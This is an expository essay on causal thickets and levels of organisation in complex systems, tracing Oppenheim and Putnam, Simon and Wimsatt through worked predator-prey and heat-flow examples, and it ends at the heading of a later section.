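# Causal thickets: when a cause cannot be placed at one level of a complex system

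## Levels, feedback and causes: what the question is

Scientists describe most complex systems at more than one level. A biologist can treat an animal as a mass of molecules, a collection of cells, or an organism that feeds and breeds. A *level* is a set of things of comparable scale or organisation that interact mostly with one another and consist of things at the level below. A *level boundary* separates the things, properties and causes at one level from those at the next. Explanations often depend on where that boundary is drawn. To *localise* the cause of a behaviour is to assign it to a particular part or level of the system, as when someone says that a drug acts on the cell and not on the organ.

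The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt used the term *causal thicket* for a system with so many connections that its levels, and the different ways of dividing it into parts, no longer have clear boundaries. It is unclear at what level the cause of such a system's behaviour lies, or whether that question has an answer. Philosophers of science have worked on versions of this problem since the 1960s, and researchers trying to explain trained neural networks have since run into it too.

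### The layered picture

Wimsatt and others reacted against a picture that the philosophers Oppenheim and Putnam set out in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958). They sorted the contents of the world into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. They ordered these levels by composition: everything above the bottom level must break down into things on the next level down, and nothing may have a part on a level higher than its own.

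Oppenheim and Putnam wanted to say how the sciences might be unified. In their terms, one branch of science *micro-reduces* another when it explains every observation that the other explains, at least as systematically, and its objects are the parts of the other's objects. Micro-reductions can be chained together, so if neurons explain psychology, biochemistry explains neurons and atomic physics explains the molecules, then atomic physics explains psychology in principle, even though nobody could carry out the derivation for a single person. They thought it utopian to try to reduce a science to a lower one without going through the levels between. They presented this account as a hypothesis that still needed empirical support. In *Levels*, Craver (2015) likens the result to a layer cake in which each layer has its own science and theories, from particle physics up to economics.

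Some things do not belong to any one level. Oppenheim and Putnam's own example is a man in a phone booth. The man belongs with the living things and the booth with the molecules, but the pair, considered as a structured whole, has no level. They did not think this was a serious problem, because they assumed that a full theory of the man and a full theory of the booth would together explain the combination. That is surely right for a phone booth, but it is much less obvious for parts that constantly change one another.

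### Causes and causal graphs

Most of the later work treats a cause as something that, if changed, would change the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* says roughly that if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way will change E. A falling barometer precedes a storm but doesn't cause it, since pushing the needle down by hand brings no rain.

Causal graphs make the idea exact. The worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) is a gas grill, with variables that include the gas level and the flame, each running from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the state of the meat, from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). Three equations connect them:

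- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

The graph has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, without acting on the effect by another route. For instance, one might set the flame by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. In the model, the chosen value replaces the equation for the flame, which removes the arrows into the flame. With the knob on high, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the meat comes out well done. If an intervention sets the flame to low instead, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3. The flame is therefore a cause of the state of the meat but not of the gas level.

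An arrow stands for a *direct* cause only relative to the variables the modeller has chosen. If the modeller adds a variable between flame and meat, such as the temperature of the grate, the arrow from flame to meat may become two arrows.

The grill has no *cycle*, that is, no path of arrows from a variable back to itself, but many systems do. In *Modelling mechanisms with causal cycles*, Clarke, Leuridan and Williamson (2013) found 154 images of causal processes in a standard medical textbook, of which 51 were at least partly cyclic.

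### Wolves and rabbits

A small cyclic system that is easy to calculate is the predator-prey model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently in the 1920s. Write *R* for the number of rabbits and *W* for the number of wolves:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = R\,(a - bW) \qquad\qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = -W\,(c - dR)$$

Left alone, rabbits multiply at the rate *a*, and wolves eat a share *bW* of them per unit of time. Wolves without food die off at the rate *c*, and rabbits add *dR* to their growth. Apart from the case where both species are extinct, the two populations stand still only at

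$$R^* = \frac{c}{d}, \qquad W^* = \frac{a}{b}.$$

Take round numbers: *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.01, *c* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.0002 per season. The equilibrium is then 1,000 rabbits and 40 wolves, with 400 rabbits born and 400 eaten each season. Start instead with 1,000 rabbits and only 20 wolves, and move forward one season at a time:

| Season | Rabbits | Wolves | Rabbits eaten before the next season |
|---|---|---|---|
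| 0 | 1,000 | 20.0 | 200 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 20.0 | 240 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 20.8 | 300 |
| 3 | 1,716 | 22.6 | 388 |
| 4 | 2,015 | 25.9 | 521 |
| 5 | 2,299 | 31.1 | 716 |
| 6 | 2,503 | 39.2 | 982 |
| 7 | 2,523 | 51.0 | 1,287 |
| 8 | 2,246 | 66.5 | 1,494 |

The rabbits flourish, the wolves follow, and once there are more than 40 wolves the rabbits decline. In the continuous equations the populations go on circling the equilibrium for ever without settling, as Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, point out. (Moving in whole seasons exaggerates the swings somewhat.)

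Single hunts change the sizes of the populations, and those sizes change how often hunts occur. If one hunt fails in season 0, the wolves eat 199 rabbits instead of 200. Season 1 then opens with 1,201 rabbits, the wolves eat 240.2 instead of 240, and season 2 has 20.804 wolves instead of 20.8. The numbers can be fractional because the variables describe averages over large populations. In the other direction, if season 0 has 40 wolves, they eat 400 rabbits instead of 200.

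Both populations also count as causes under the intervention test. Mooij and colleagues imagine wardens who hold the number of wolves fixed by shooting any excess and releasing wolves from a reserve. If the wardens keep the number at 20, there are about 4,300 rabbits in season 8 instead of 2,246. If they hold the rabbits at 1,000 instead, the number of wolves stays at 20 and never reaches 66.

The model also shows that locating a cause by where its effect appears can mislead. If better grass raises *a* from 0.4 to 0.5, the change acts on the rabbits, but their equilibrium number stays at 1,000 while the equilibrium number of wolves rises from 40 to 50.

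### Unrolling the loop

"Wolves control rabbits and rabbits control wolves" describes a chain of causes through time rather than a circle, as the table shows when each variable has a date. The numbers of rabbits and wolves in season 0 are causes of both numbers in season 1, which are causes of both numbers in season 2. No arrow points back to an earlier season.

Clarke and colleagues apply the same method to head injuries. Damage to the brain makes it swell, the swelling raises the pressure inside the skull, which cuts off oxygen, and the lack of oxygen does further damage. Nothing here causes itself, because a change in oxygen now leads to a change in oxygen *later*. They also observe that the kind of feedback one sees depends on how long one watches. Someone who stopped watching after season 6 in the table would see two populations growing together, with no sign of a check on either.

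Mooij and colleagues also show how to read a cyclic graph without dates, as a description of the resting states that the other variables reach when one is held fixed. This reading has conditions, since equations with cycles may have no unique solution, as Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025) warn in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*. They list predator-prey ecology among the systems that suit a timeless cyclic model. That is fair for populations that settle, but the plain Lotka-Volterra equations never do, so they need the dated chain.

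So circularity alone does not defeat causal analysis. But unrolling a cycle requires a delay between cause and effect, and Clarke and colleagues set aside simultaneous causation, which they say models of mechanisms rarely if ever contain. There is no delay between a population and its members. When a rabbit dies, the population is immediately one smaller. If the size of a population and the animals in it both cause what happens next, they do so at the same time, and dating them cannot put one before the other.

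### Is the size of a population a further cause?

A *micro-variable* belongs to the detailed description of a system, such as the position of a particular rabbit or the hunger of a particular wolf. Many micro-variables together fix the value of a *macro-variable*, as the individual rabbits fix the rabbit count, *R*. The count does not fix the micro-variables in turn, because many different arrangements of rabbits give the same count. Philosophers call this *multiple realisability*.

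Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, give a precise condition for a macro-description to work. Let *a* now stand for the complete state of all the animals, let *E*<sub>micro</sub> be the rule that carries this state forward in time, let *E*<sub>macro</sub> be the rule for the counts, and let Φ be the act of counting. The macro-description works if

$$\Phi(E_{\text{micro}}(a)) = E_{\text{macro}}(\Phi(a)).$$

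One can let wolves and rabbits live through a season and then count them, or count them first and apply the Lotka-Volterra rule to the totals. If both methods give the same numbers, the counts have dynamics of their own, which one can follow without knowing anything else about the animals. In practice the match is approximate and holds only under certain conditions. For example, it fails if all the wolves are in one valley and all the rabbits are in the next, because the totals are the same as before but no hunting takes place.

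If the condition holds, we can still ask whether *R* is a cause in addition to the rabbits or just a short way of talking about them. The argument for redescription is that wolves meet individual rabbits, never a population. Given every animal's position and state, the hunts follow from which animals are near each other, and the count adds nothing to the explanation. The argument for counting *R* as a cause is that it picks out what makes a difference to the number of rabbits eaten. Swapping one rabbit for another like it doesn't change that number, while adding 200 rabbits raises it from 200 to 240 in a season. The full list of animals contains this information too, but mixed with facts that don't affect the total.

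Some of this disagreement arises because people mean different things by "cause". *Causal Models*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that causal models assume that causes make a difference to their effects. The models do not assume that a physical process must connect the two. Someone who does require such a process will accept a wolf's bite as a cause but doubt that a head count can be one. People also disagree about what kind of thing can be a cause. *The Metaphysics of Causation*, in the same encyclopedia, describes a popular view that causes are events, such as a hunt, while users of causal models often take them to be values of variables, such as *W* = 51.

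But definitions do not settle the whole problem. Even if we accept a difference-making account of causation, nobody can change the number of rabbits without adding or removing particular rabbits, so it is unclear what an intervention on the number alone would be. Carroll and Parola argue that a macro-pattern can deserve to count as real even though the micro-dynamics fixes it completely, because it is remarkable that so little information predicts so much. That seems right about the pattern, but their account deliberately covers only states and their evolution, leaving causal dependence aside. One could therefore accept all of it and still hold that the individual rabbits do all the causing.

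An artificial neural network, a program that turns an input such as a sentence into numbers and passes them through a series of *layers*, raises the same puzzle. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by *weights* and adds the products, usually with a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*, which goes on to later layers. With inputs 3 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −1, for example, a unit has the activation 0.5. If the desired output was 1, the *loss*, a measure of error, might be the squared difference, 0.25. *Training* makes many small changes to the weights that tend to lower the loss. Raising the weight of 0.5 to 0.6, for instance, changes the activation to 0.8 and the loss to 0.04. Large networks have billions of weights. Weights and activations are micro-variables, while "the network has identified the sentence as French"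 gives the value of a macro-variable. Layers are not levels, because they follow one another in the order of calculation and a later layer does not consist of the units of an earlier one.

### Three claims to keep apart

Suppose someone asks whether the cause of the rabbits' decline after season 7 lies in the individual hunts or in the size of the wolf population. Three different sceptical replies are easy to confuse.

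The most modest claim is that we cannot find out, perhaps because only the yearly counts survive and nobody recorded the hunts. This claim is about evidence, so there may still be a fact that better records would reveal.

Another possible reply is that there are several correct answers. *Looking for Levels* (Miller 2024) discusses an example of a squirrel and an oak tree from the philosopher Angela Potochnik and the ecologist Brian McGill. Sorted by organisation, the two share a level because both are individual organisms. Sorted by scale, they do not, because an oak interacts with a whole population of squirrels over its lifetime. The choice between these schemes depends on the purpose of the sorting and can't be settled by further observation of squirrels. For such cases, Craver suggests asking what kind of item one is sorting, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two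 items on the same level. Having several answers does not make any of them arbitrary. Miller compares this to a computer file, which may sit at different folder depths on two machines, though its depth on each is an objective matter.

The radical reply is that, even with all the evidence and a fully specified question, there is no fact about which level the cause is on. Miller reports that the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker makes a limited version of this claim about things, not causes. She holds that a whole is on a higher level than its parts, but that there is no general fact about whether two separate wholes are on the same level. Anyone who wants to say the same of causes needs an argument that rules out two other explanations. A long search for a cause's level could fail because the fact is hard to discover, and two classifications could be equally good because the question is ambiguous.

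## 1962 to 1994: how Wimsatt came to describe causal thickets

Wimsatt's account of systems without clear levels began from the social scientist Herbert Simon's account of systems that have them. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon asked how anyone can understand a system with a great many interacting parts. Part of his answer was that many such systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. For example, two people in the same department of a firm usually have more to do with each other than with people in other departments, and the forces that hold a molecule together are stronger than the forces between molecules.

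Simon's main example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, while in the long run the rooms affect one another only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is then enough to track the whole building.

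### A building with four rooms

The arithmetic is easier to see in a smaller building, which is an illustration and not Simon's own. Four rooms stand in a square. Rooms 1 and 2 exchange heat at rate *a*, and so do rooms 3 and 4. Rooms 1 and 3 exchange heat at rate *e*, and so do rooms 2 and 4. Rooms diagonally opposite share no wall. The temperature of room 1 then obeys

$$\frac{dT_1}{dt} = a\,(T_2 - T_1) + e\,(T_3 - T_1),$$

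and the other rooms obey equations of the same form. The average temperature of the building never changes. Three differences describe everything else:

- *P* = (*T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub>) − (*T*<sub>3</sub> + *T*<sub>4</sub>), which decays at rate 2*e*
- *Q* = (*T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>3</sub>) − (*T*<sub>2</sub> + *T*<sub>4</sub>), which decays at rate 2*a*
- *R* = (*T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>4</sub>) − (*T*<sub>2</sub> + *T*<sub>3</sub>), which decays at rate 2*a* + 2*e*

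To get the first rate, we add the equations for rooms 1 and 2. The heat they exchange with each other cancels out, which leaves −*eP*. Rooms 3 and 4 gain what rooms 1 and 2 lose, so *P* changes at the rate −2*eP*. The other two rates follow in the same way.

In this example, *a* is 1 per hour and the rooms start at 30, 12, 20 and 10 degrees. The table gives their temperatures for a small *e* and for an *e* equal to *a*.

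| *e* | Hours | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 22.2 | 19.7 | 15.7 | 14.4 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 19.4 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

When *e* is 0.01, *Q* halves about every 21 minutes and *P* only about every 35 hours. After three hours, rooms 1 and 2 act as one warm unit and rooms 3 and 4 as one cool unit, and they continue to for days. If room 1 starts four degrees warmer, then three hours later rooms 1 and 2 are each about 1.9 degrees warmer than they would have been, while rooms 3 and 4 are only 0.06 degrees warmer. If room 2 starts four degrees warmer instead, the result is almost the same. It makes sense to call the heat of the *pair* the cause of anything that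 happens after the first few hours, because it no longer matters which room the heat came from.

When *e* equals *a*, none of this holds. Four extra degrees in room 1 now warm rooms 2 and 3 by the same amount, and swapping the labels on those two rooms would not change the equations. The grouping 1-2/3-4 is therefore no better than 1-3/2-4, and no further measurement would give a reason to prefer either. One thermometer per pair would never be enough, because the two rooms in a pair reach the same temperature no sooner than the pairs do.

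The rate of change of the pair average *P* depends only on *P*, whatever the values of *a* and *e*, and the same is true of *Q* and *R*. All three ways of pairing the rooms, even the diagonal one, therefore meet the condition that Carroll and Parola set for a working macro-description, so meeting it is not enough to make a pair a natural unit. The pairing 1-2/3-4 stands out at small *e* because one can soon work out every room's temperature from its averages.

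### Why nature might favour groups

Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, and that how few depends on how weak the links between groups must be. But he thought such systems are common in nature, and he explained why with a story about two watchmakers.

Simon describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. An unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker puts it down to answer the telephone. Tempus adds the parts one by one until the watch is complete. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only a little work when he is interrupted. If there is a one in a hundred chance of a call each time either man adds a part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon used the story to argue that complex things evolve much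 faster where stable intermediate forms exist, so the complex things we find will mostly have parts within parts. He did not intend the figure of 4,000 as a serious biological estimate.

Simon also noted exceptions. Household consumption has strong links to most industries in an economy, so it does not fit neatly into any one group. Nerve cells and telephone wires carry strong and specific influences over long distances, so closeness in space is a poor guide to which things interact. He admitted that any important complex systems that lack this structure may largely escape our observation and understanding, since analysing them would take more memory and calculation than we have. The world might therefore look hierarchical because we miss the parts that are not, but Simon thought it was at least half the truth that we understand the world because it is hierarchical.

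### Descriptive and interactional complexity

*Complexity and Organization* (Wimsatt, 1974) began with Simon's remark that someone who believes in reducing wholes to parts in principle may still have to study them as wholes in practice. Philosophers had tended to admit the practical difficulties and then dismiss them. Wimsatt reported a growing feeling that these difficulties deserved another look.

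In a later essay, Wimsatt traced this work partly to the biologist Richard Levins, who in 1970 had divided systems into aggregate, composed and evolved ones. The properties of an aggregate system are statistics of its parts, such as an average. In a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, the arrangement of the parts also matters. An inductor, a capacitor and a resistor can oscillate when connected in the right way to a voltage source, though none of them oscillates alone. An engineer can still learn all about each part by studying it in isolation. In an evolved system, the parts have changed together over a long history, and it may be hard even to decide what the relevant parts are. Wimsatt wanted to study evolved systems with the tools that work for composed ones, by applying several partial descriptions to the same system at once.

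He called such a partial description a *perspective*. It divides a system into parts and variables to address certain problems, as anatomy, physiology and genetics each do with an organism. Using several perspectives can cause trouble in two ways. *Descriptive complexity* arises when perspectives divide the system into parts whose boundaries do not coincide. *Interactional complexity* grows as variables in one perspective affect variables in another.

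The four rooms can show the difference. Let *e* be small again, so that rooms 1 and 2 form one group by heat flow and rooms 3 and 4 form another. Suppose that rooms 1 and 3 share one electrical circuit and rooms 2 and 4 share another. The heating engineer and the electrician now divide the same building in different ways, which makes it descriptively complex. This does little harm if the circuits power only clocks, because each can work without consulting the other. But if every room has an electric heater, a blown fuse on the first circuit will cool rooms 1 and 3, which will then draw heat from rooms 2 and 4 through the thin walls. The boundaries haven't moved, but causes now cross them, so neither the engineer nor the electrician can explain the temperatures alone.

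Interactional complexity depends partly on what one wants to know. Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, points out that problems usually arise from purposes, so a system may be simple for some purposes and complex for others. For example, a tenant who only wants to know why the clock has stopped doesn't need to know about the walls.

### Selection and influence from above

In the same year as *Complexity and Organization*, the psychologist Donald Campbell published a paper on *downward causation*, the influence of a whole, or of its higher-level properties, on its parts. The influence he described works through natural selection. For example, fast rabbits escape wolves more often and leave more young, so after many generations the gene variants that make rabbits fast are common. Explaining why those variants are common requires mentioning running, hunting and wolves, which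 all belong to levels far above DNA.

Umerez (2016), in *Biological Organization from a Hierarchical Perspective*, notes that opposition to Campbell's concept of downward causation has been widespread, even among people who are not strict reductionists. The version that works through selection is milder than the name suggests. A rabbit's escape affects gene frequencies in later generations, not the rabbit's own molecules as it runs, so every step can be dated, as with the unrolled cycles of predators and prey. It remains open whether the rabbit's speed causes anything beyond what its molecules cause, a question the philosopher Jaegwon Kim later pressed with his exclusion argument. Campbell's idea does show that a complete explanation of the parts may have to mention the wholes.

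Wimsatt went further in a footnote, suggesting that selection may be the only systematic way for an event to have effects at lower levels. That seems too strong, because a fever changes the rate of chemical reactions in cells throughout the body within hours, without any selection taking place in that time, although selection presumably shaped the capacity for fever.

The term "causal thicket" appears two years after Campbell's paper, in Wimsatt's "Reductionism, Levels of Organization, and the Mind-Body Problem" (1976). The mind-body problem helps explain the term. Someone who proposes that a thought is a certain brain state is saying that descriptions from two levels refer to the same thing. This works well when it is clear which things are parts of which others. Wimsatt thought this was often unclear in the case of minds, which would leave the proposal without definite things to identify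 with each other.

### Robustness: a test of what is real

Wimsatt gave his fullest account in 1994. He wanted to argue that levels, perspectives and thickets are features of the world, not just habits of description, so he first needed a test for what is real. He took the test from Levins and called it *robustness*. A thing is robust if people can detect, measure, derive or produce it in several independent ways.

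This is because, if three methods each have a one in five chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than one in a hundred. The chance never falls to zero, but Wimsatt did not think anything in science offers certainty. He pointed out that philosophers had been using something like this test without noticing it. In the seventeenth century they held that shape is really in objects, while colour arises from our interaction with them. We can check an object's shape by both sight and touch, but its colour only by sight.

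Agreement between methods is good evidence only if the methods are independent, and people often get this wrong. Wimsatt's example is the bacterial mesosome, which biologists saw under the electron microscope and took for a new part of the cell. It appeared after several kinds of preparation, which suggested it was real, but its size and number varied with the preparation in ways that a real part of the cell should not. By the mid-1980s researchers had recipes for producing mesosomes and for avoiding them, and most now regard them as damage done by the preparation. Wimsatt is just as critical of IQ tests. Their makers kept questions whose results agreed with older tests, so the agreement between old and new tests was not independent support for either.

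Wimsatt used robustness to argue against the view that only the lowest level is fully real. A rabbit population, for example, is clearly robust, because ecologists can estimate it from traps, from droppings or from the number of wolf cubs that survive. Cells and people are robust too. But this leaves much of the dispute over causes unresolved. Someone who thinks that only individual rabbits are causes can agree that there really are 1,000 rabbits, and that several good methods give that number. Robustness is a good reason to believe that a macro-variable is real but a weaker reason to call it a cause. That reason is stronger when the independent methods include interventions, such as releasing rabbits in one valley and fencing wolves out of another, and these all change later hunting as the count predicts.

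### Levels as peaks of regularity

Wimsatt refused to define levels strictly, and remarked that the one sentence in which he described them contained at least five qualifiers, all apparently necessary. He came closest to a definition when he called levels "local maxima of regularity and predictability" among the possible ways of organising matter.

He draws this as a wavy line, plotting how regular and predictable things are against their size on a logarithmic scale. The line peaks sharply at the size of atoms, because atoms come in definite kinds that behave dependably. It peaks again at the size of molecules and dips between peaks. On this view, scientists build theories about atoms and molecules because the same effort yields more at the peaks, and they are not imposing a scheme on nature by doing so.

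Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, shows what the dips are like. The particle has to be small enough that the blows of the surrounding molecules don't cancel out, and large enough for us to see and follow. A speck of dust and a bacterium both qualify, although they have little else in common. Each visible jerk comes from a brief imbalance among a great many collisions. Such a cluster of collisions is hard to treat as an object on the particle's own level, because it vanishes at once and its boundaries depend on the observer's eyesight and the magnification. So scientists explain the motion by referring to both the molecules, at a lower level, and the observer, at a higher one.

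Size is only a rough guide to level. Wimsatt mentions a discussion in *Nature* in the 1970s of whether a microscopic black hole had caused the 1908 explosion over Siberia. A black hole the size of a bacterium would not jitter. It would respond to the matter around it only in bulk, while everything nearby would respond to it individually. Wimsatt draws from this another way to order things by level. If A responds to B only as part of an average, while B responds to A as an individual, then A is on the higher level. He thinks this condition is probably sufficient but not necessary. Applied to Potochnik and McGill's squirrel and oak tree, it puts the oak above the squirrel, because the oak responds to squirrels as a population while the squirrel responds to that particular oak. This agrees with sorting by scale, though someone who cares about organisation could fairly reply that the test measures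 something else.

Wimsatt's idea of *dynamical autonomy* is the most useful for the question of causes. A macro-state can usually be produced by a huge number of different micro-states, and it usually lasts much longer than any one of them. Most small changes at the lower level must therefore make no difference at the upper one. Heredity is his best example. Children of the same parents typically differ at thousands of places in their genes, and a single change in a gene can have large effects, as in sickle-cell anaemia. Yet children resemble their parents, so changes with such large effects must be the exception.

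This gives a reason to put some causes on the upper level. Citing a detail in an explanation implies that it mattered. If any of a million other arrangements of molecules would have produced the same outcome, listing the actual arrangement is misleading, even if the list is accurate. Wimsatt adds that the lower level is still needed to explain why the macro-state is stable. Dividing the explanation this way is sensible, but it works only as long as the upper level is insensitive to most of what happens below.

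### Why levels blur

Wimsatt expected this insensitivity to weaken as things become more complex. An atom has few properties through which other things can affect it, while an animal has many, and different things affect it through different properties. More complex things of the same general kind also vary more in size and make-up. On the wavy line, the peaks become lower and broader until they merge, and it becomes harder to assign a thing one level that holds in every context. He thought the peaks probably sharpen again at the scale of planets and stars, where large bodies interact mostly in bulk.

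A detector can also connect levels directly, by passing on the effects of small events that would normally average out before reaching the level above. The human eye can respond to a single photon, and Wimsatt estimates that it takes about ten to carry information. Ten photons have very little energy, but they may make an animal run away.

He borrowed the term *level leakage* for such connections and gave an example from his own experience. Around 1980, he and a group of other users helped program a module for a Hewlett-Packard pocket calculator. The designers had blocked users from the part of the memory that ran the machine. A fault in some early models let users create instructions that the designers never intended, and these instructions worked on every calculator of the type, including those without the fault. Users could then control individual elements of the display and make some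 programs much faster. They also found new ways to crash the machine. They needed to know far more about the hardware than ordinary users did, because its details now affected what the calculator did from day to day.

Evolution tends to create leaks of this kind. A hare benefits from turning unpredictably, while its predator benefits from anticipating the turns. Both will use any helpful clue, from a scent molecule to the movement of a herd. Wimsatt expected such contests to produce positive feedback and chaotic behaviour, so that biological regularities hold only when many conditions are met. This lets him answer Simon that selection favours stable units that can be assembled quickly, but once those units exist, it can also favour connections that cut across them. He says explicitly that in some circumstances selection favours simplicity and separate modules.

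### Perspectives that cut across levels

As levels blur, scientists rely more on perspectives. By 1994 Wimsatt was using "perspective" for things as varied as a species' ecological niche and a person's point of view, and he admitted he was unsure whether they form a single kind. The perspectives that matter for thickets are those of the 1974 paper. Each spans several levels without covering everything at any of them, and everyone who uses it knows it is incomplete. It is enough on its own for solving some problems but not others. Wimsatt thought "sections" might have been a better name, after the drawings in which architects and anatomists show a structure cut through at a chosen angle.

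An anatomist, for example, treats the pancreas as one organ. A physiologist who studies blood sugar groups its insulin-producing cells with the liver and the muscles, and one who studies digestion groups its enzyme-producing cells with the gut. Neither the pancreas nor the blood-sugar system is part of the other, because much of the pancreas does something else and the system also includes the liver and muscles. The anatomist and the physiologist agree about the cells and about the whole animal, but at the sizes in between, neither description is at a lower level than the other.

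Wimsatt concludes that at these sizes one often cannot say what is composed of what, even though the system is entirely material. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether anatomical features consist of physiological processes or the other way round. Two overlapping sets of cells are no more mysterious than two overlapping committees, and listing the cells in each would settle what each consists of, so a critic may find his conclusion too dramatic. But the list wouldn't rank the sets, and people who ask at which level a cause lies are asking for a ranking. If a patient's diabetes follows from an inflamed pancreas, one can locate the cause in an organ or in the regulation of blood sugar, and neither answer is more fundamental.

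In this account, levels are a special case of perspectives in which the parts nest neatly, so that each part at one level is a whole system at the next level down. Perspectives alone do not support the radical claim that there is no fact about where a cause lies, since both answers about the diabetes are correct and each has a clear meaning.

### The thicket

Wimsatt reserves the term "causal thicket" for the condition in which perspectives lose their boundaries too, "a situation of disorder and boundary ambiguities". In his account, a perspective keeps its identity partly by having problems that its users can solve without outside help. In more complex systems, more of the problems need two or more perspectives together. If the same two or three are often combined, a new field may form around them, as psycholinguistics did. If the combinations are too many and too varied for that, it becomes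 hard to say which perspective a problem belongs to, and then where one perspective stops and another starts.

Wimsatt predicts that people who study a causal thicket will argue unusually often about methods, the meaning of key terms, and how to divide the system, or whether to divide it at all. Supporters of every successful theory will claim that it covers the disputed area. In a thicket, a theory can seem to apply to everything even as its hold on its own subject weakens, and Wimsatt cites behaviourism a generation earlier as a case. He saw the same pattern among the connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units. Some of them expected every interesting mental property to be spread over the whole network, while others denied that there were any mental properties because they could not find them at any location.

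Such quarrels are not a reliable test for a causal thicket. Young sciences quarrel about terms whether or not their subject is a thicket, and so do people competing for the same posts. Wimsatt allows that problems may cross boundaries because of how the world is or because we have organised our concepts badly, and says that these are harder to tell apart in a thicket. He expects an unusually large share of the disputes to go away if the parties learn to talk to one another, so those disputes are probably not about missing facts.

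Wimsatt's boldest claim is that the neurophysiological, psychological and social realms are mostly thickets. He writes that most complex problems in the rest of biology, apart from some areas of development, involve levels, perspectives or both. Earlier in the same paper he is more careful, saying that much of psychology and the social sciences seems to be either a thicket or a mixture of levels, perspectives and thickets. He gives no count of interactions or of cross-boundary problems for any of these fields, so the claim is best read as an informed judgement. He also allows that a thicket is sometimes orderly enough locally for a particular problem to belong to one level or perspective. Even if the brain is a thicket, then, it may still be possible to say where the cause of a particular tremor lies.

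### What feedback has to do with it

Wimsatt defines a causal thicket by disorder and ambiguous boundaries. Feedback from higher to lower levels is part of his account of how a system can become a thicket. A common gloss on the term, "dense micro-macro feedback", is therefore narrower than what he wrote.

Wimsatt sets out the steps in a diagram, with arrows showing the direction of explanation. In the simplest arrangement, each level explains the one above it, as in Oppenheim and Putnam's picture. Selection then adds arrows that run back down, a point for which he cites Campbell. With this feedback, organisms can develop the kind of complex organisation that calls for several perspectives. Finally, as more causes cross from one perspective to another, the boundaries between perspectives become ambiguous and the result is a thicket. Wimsatt offers the sequence as a classification of kinds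 of complexity, and warns against reading it as a history that every system goes through.

A system can have feedback between levels and still have clear levels. In the predator-prey model, for example, a rabbit is easy to distinguish from a population of rabbits. Boundaries can also be unclear when no higher level influences a lower one. When *e* equals *a* in the four-room building, there are two equally good ways to pair the rooms, and all the heat flows between rooms of the same size. (The building is too simple to be a thicket, since anyone can describe all four rooms without pairing them.) Readers who look only for loops between micro and macro will therefore find thickets where there are none, and miss cases in which the difficulty comes from divisions that cut across each other.

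### Is "thicket" just a name for what is left over?

Near the end of the paper, Wimsatt raises an objection to his own idea. He has described thickets mostly by what they lack, whereas he described levels and perspectives by their features, so "causal thicket" could be a wastebasket category for whatever fits nowhere else.

Wimsatt replies by questioning what we treat as normal. Most of the ways in which causes could be connected would presumably be tangles, and well-separated levels would be rare. So thickets might be the generic condition, and levels would need explaining. He calls the idea of such a universe absurd, since we could not survive in it, but not absurd *a priori*. He adds that we can say something about when to expect levels, perspectives and thickets, and about what each means for the people who study them.

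The first half of this reply is weaker than it seems. Simon had already said that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of conceivable systems, and had explained why nature contains so many of them. Brains and economies are not random samples of possible networks, so we learn little about them by asking what most possible networks are like. A large category can also still be a leftover. Most possible heaps of bricks are not houses, but we don't learn how to study a heap by calling it "not a house". The second half is better. It claims that thickets arise where organisms have evolved to use information from many levels, and that people who study them run into problems no single perspective can solve. These claims could turn out to be false, so the term has some content.

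Some thickets must reflect only our ignorance, and would turn into ordinary levels if we knew enough. Wimsatt's hope that many disputes will end suggests that he thought so too. But this can't be true of every thicket. In the four-room building with *e* equal to *a*, we know every wall and every temperature, and there is still no best way to pair the rooms. Wimsatt doesn't say how many problems must cross the boundaries, or how strong the crossing causes must be, before a system counts as a thicket. Two neuroscientists could therefore agree about every connection in a brain and still disagree about whether to call it one. He restated the account in 2021, after Craver had criticised the view of levels on which it rests.

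## 1989 to 2016: Kim's exclusion argument and Humphreys on where levels begin and end

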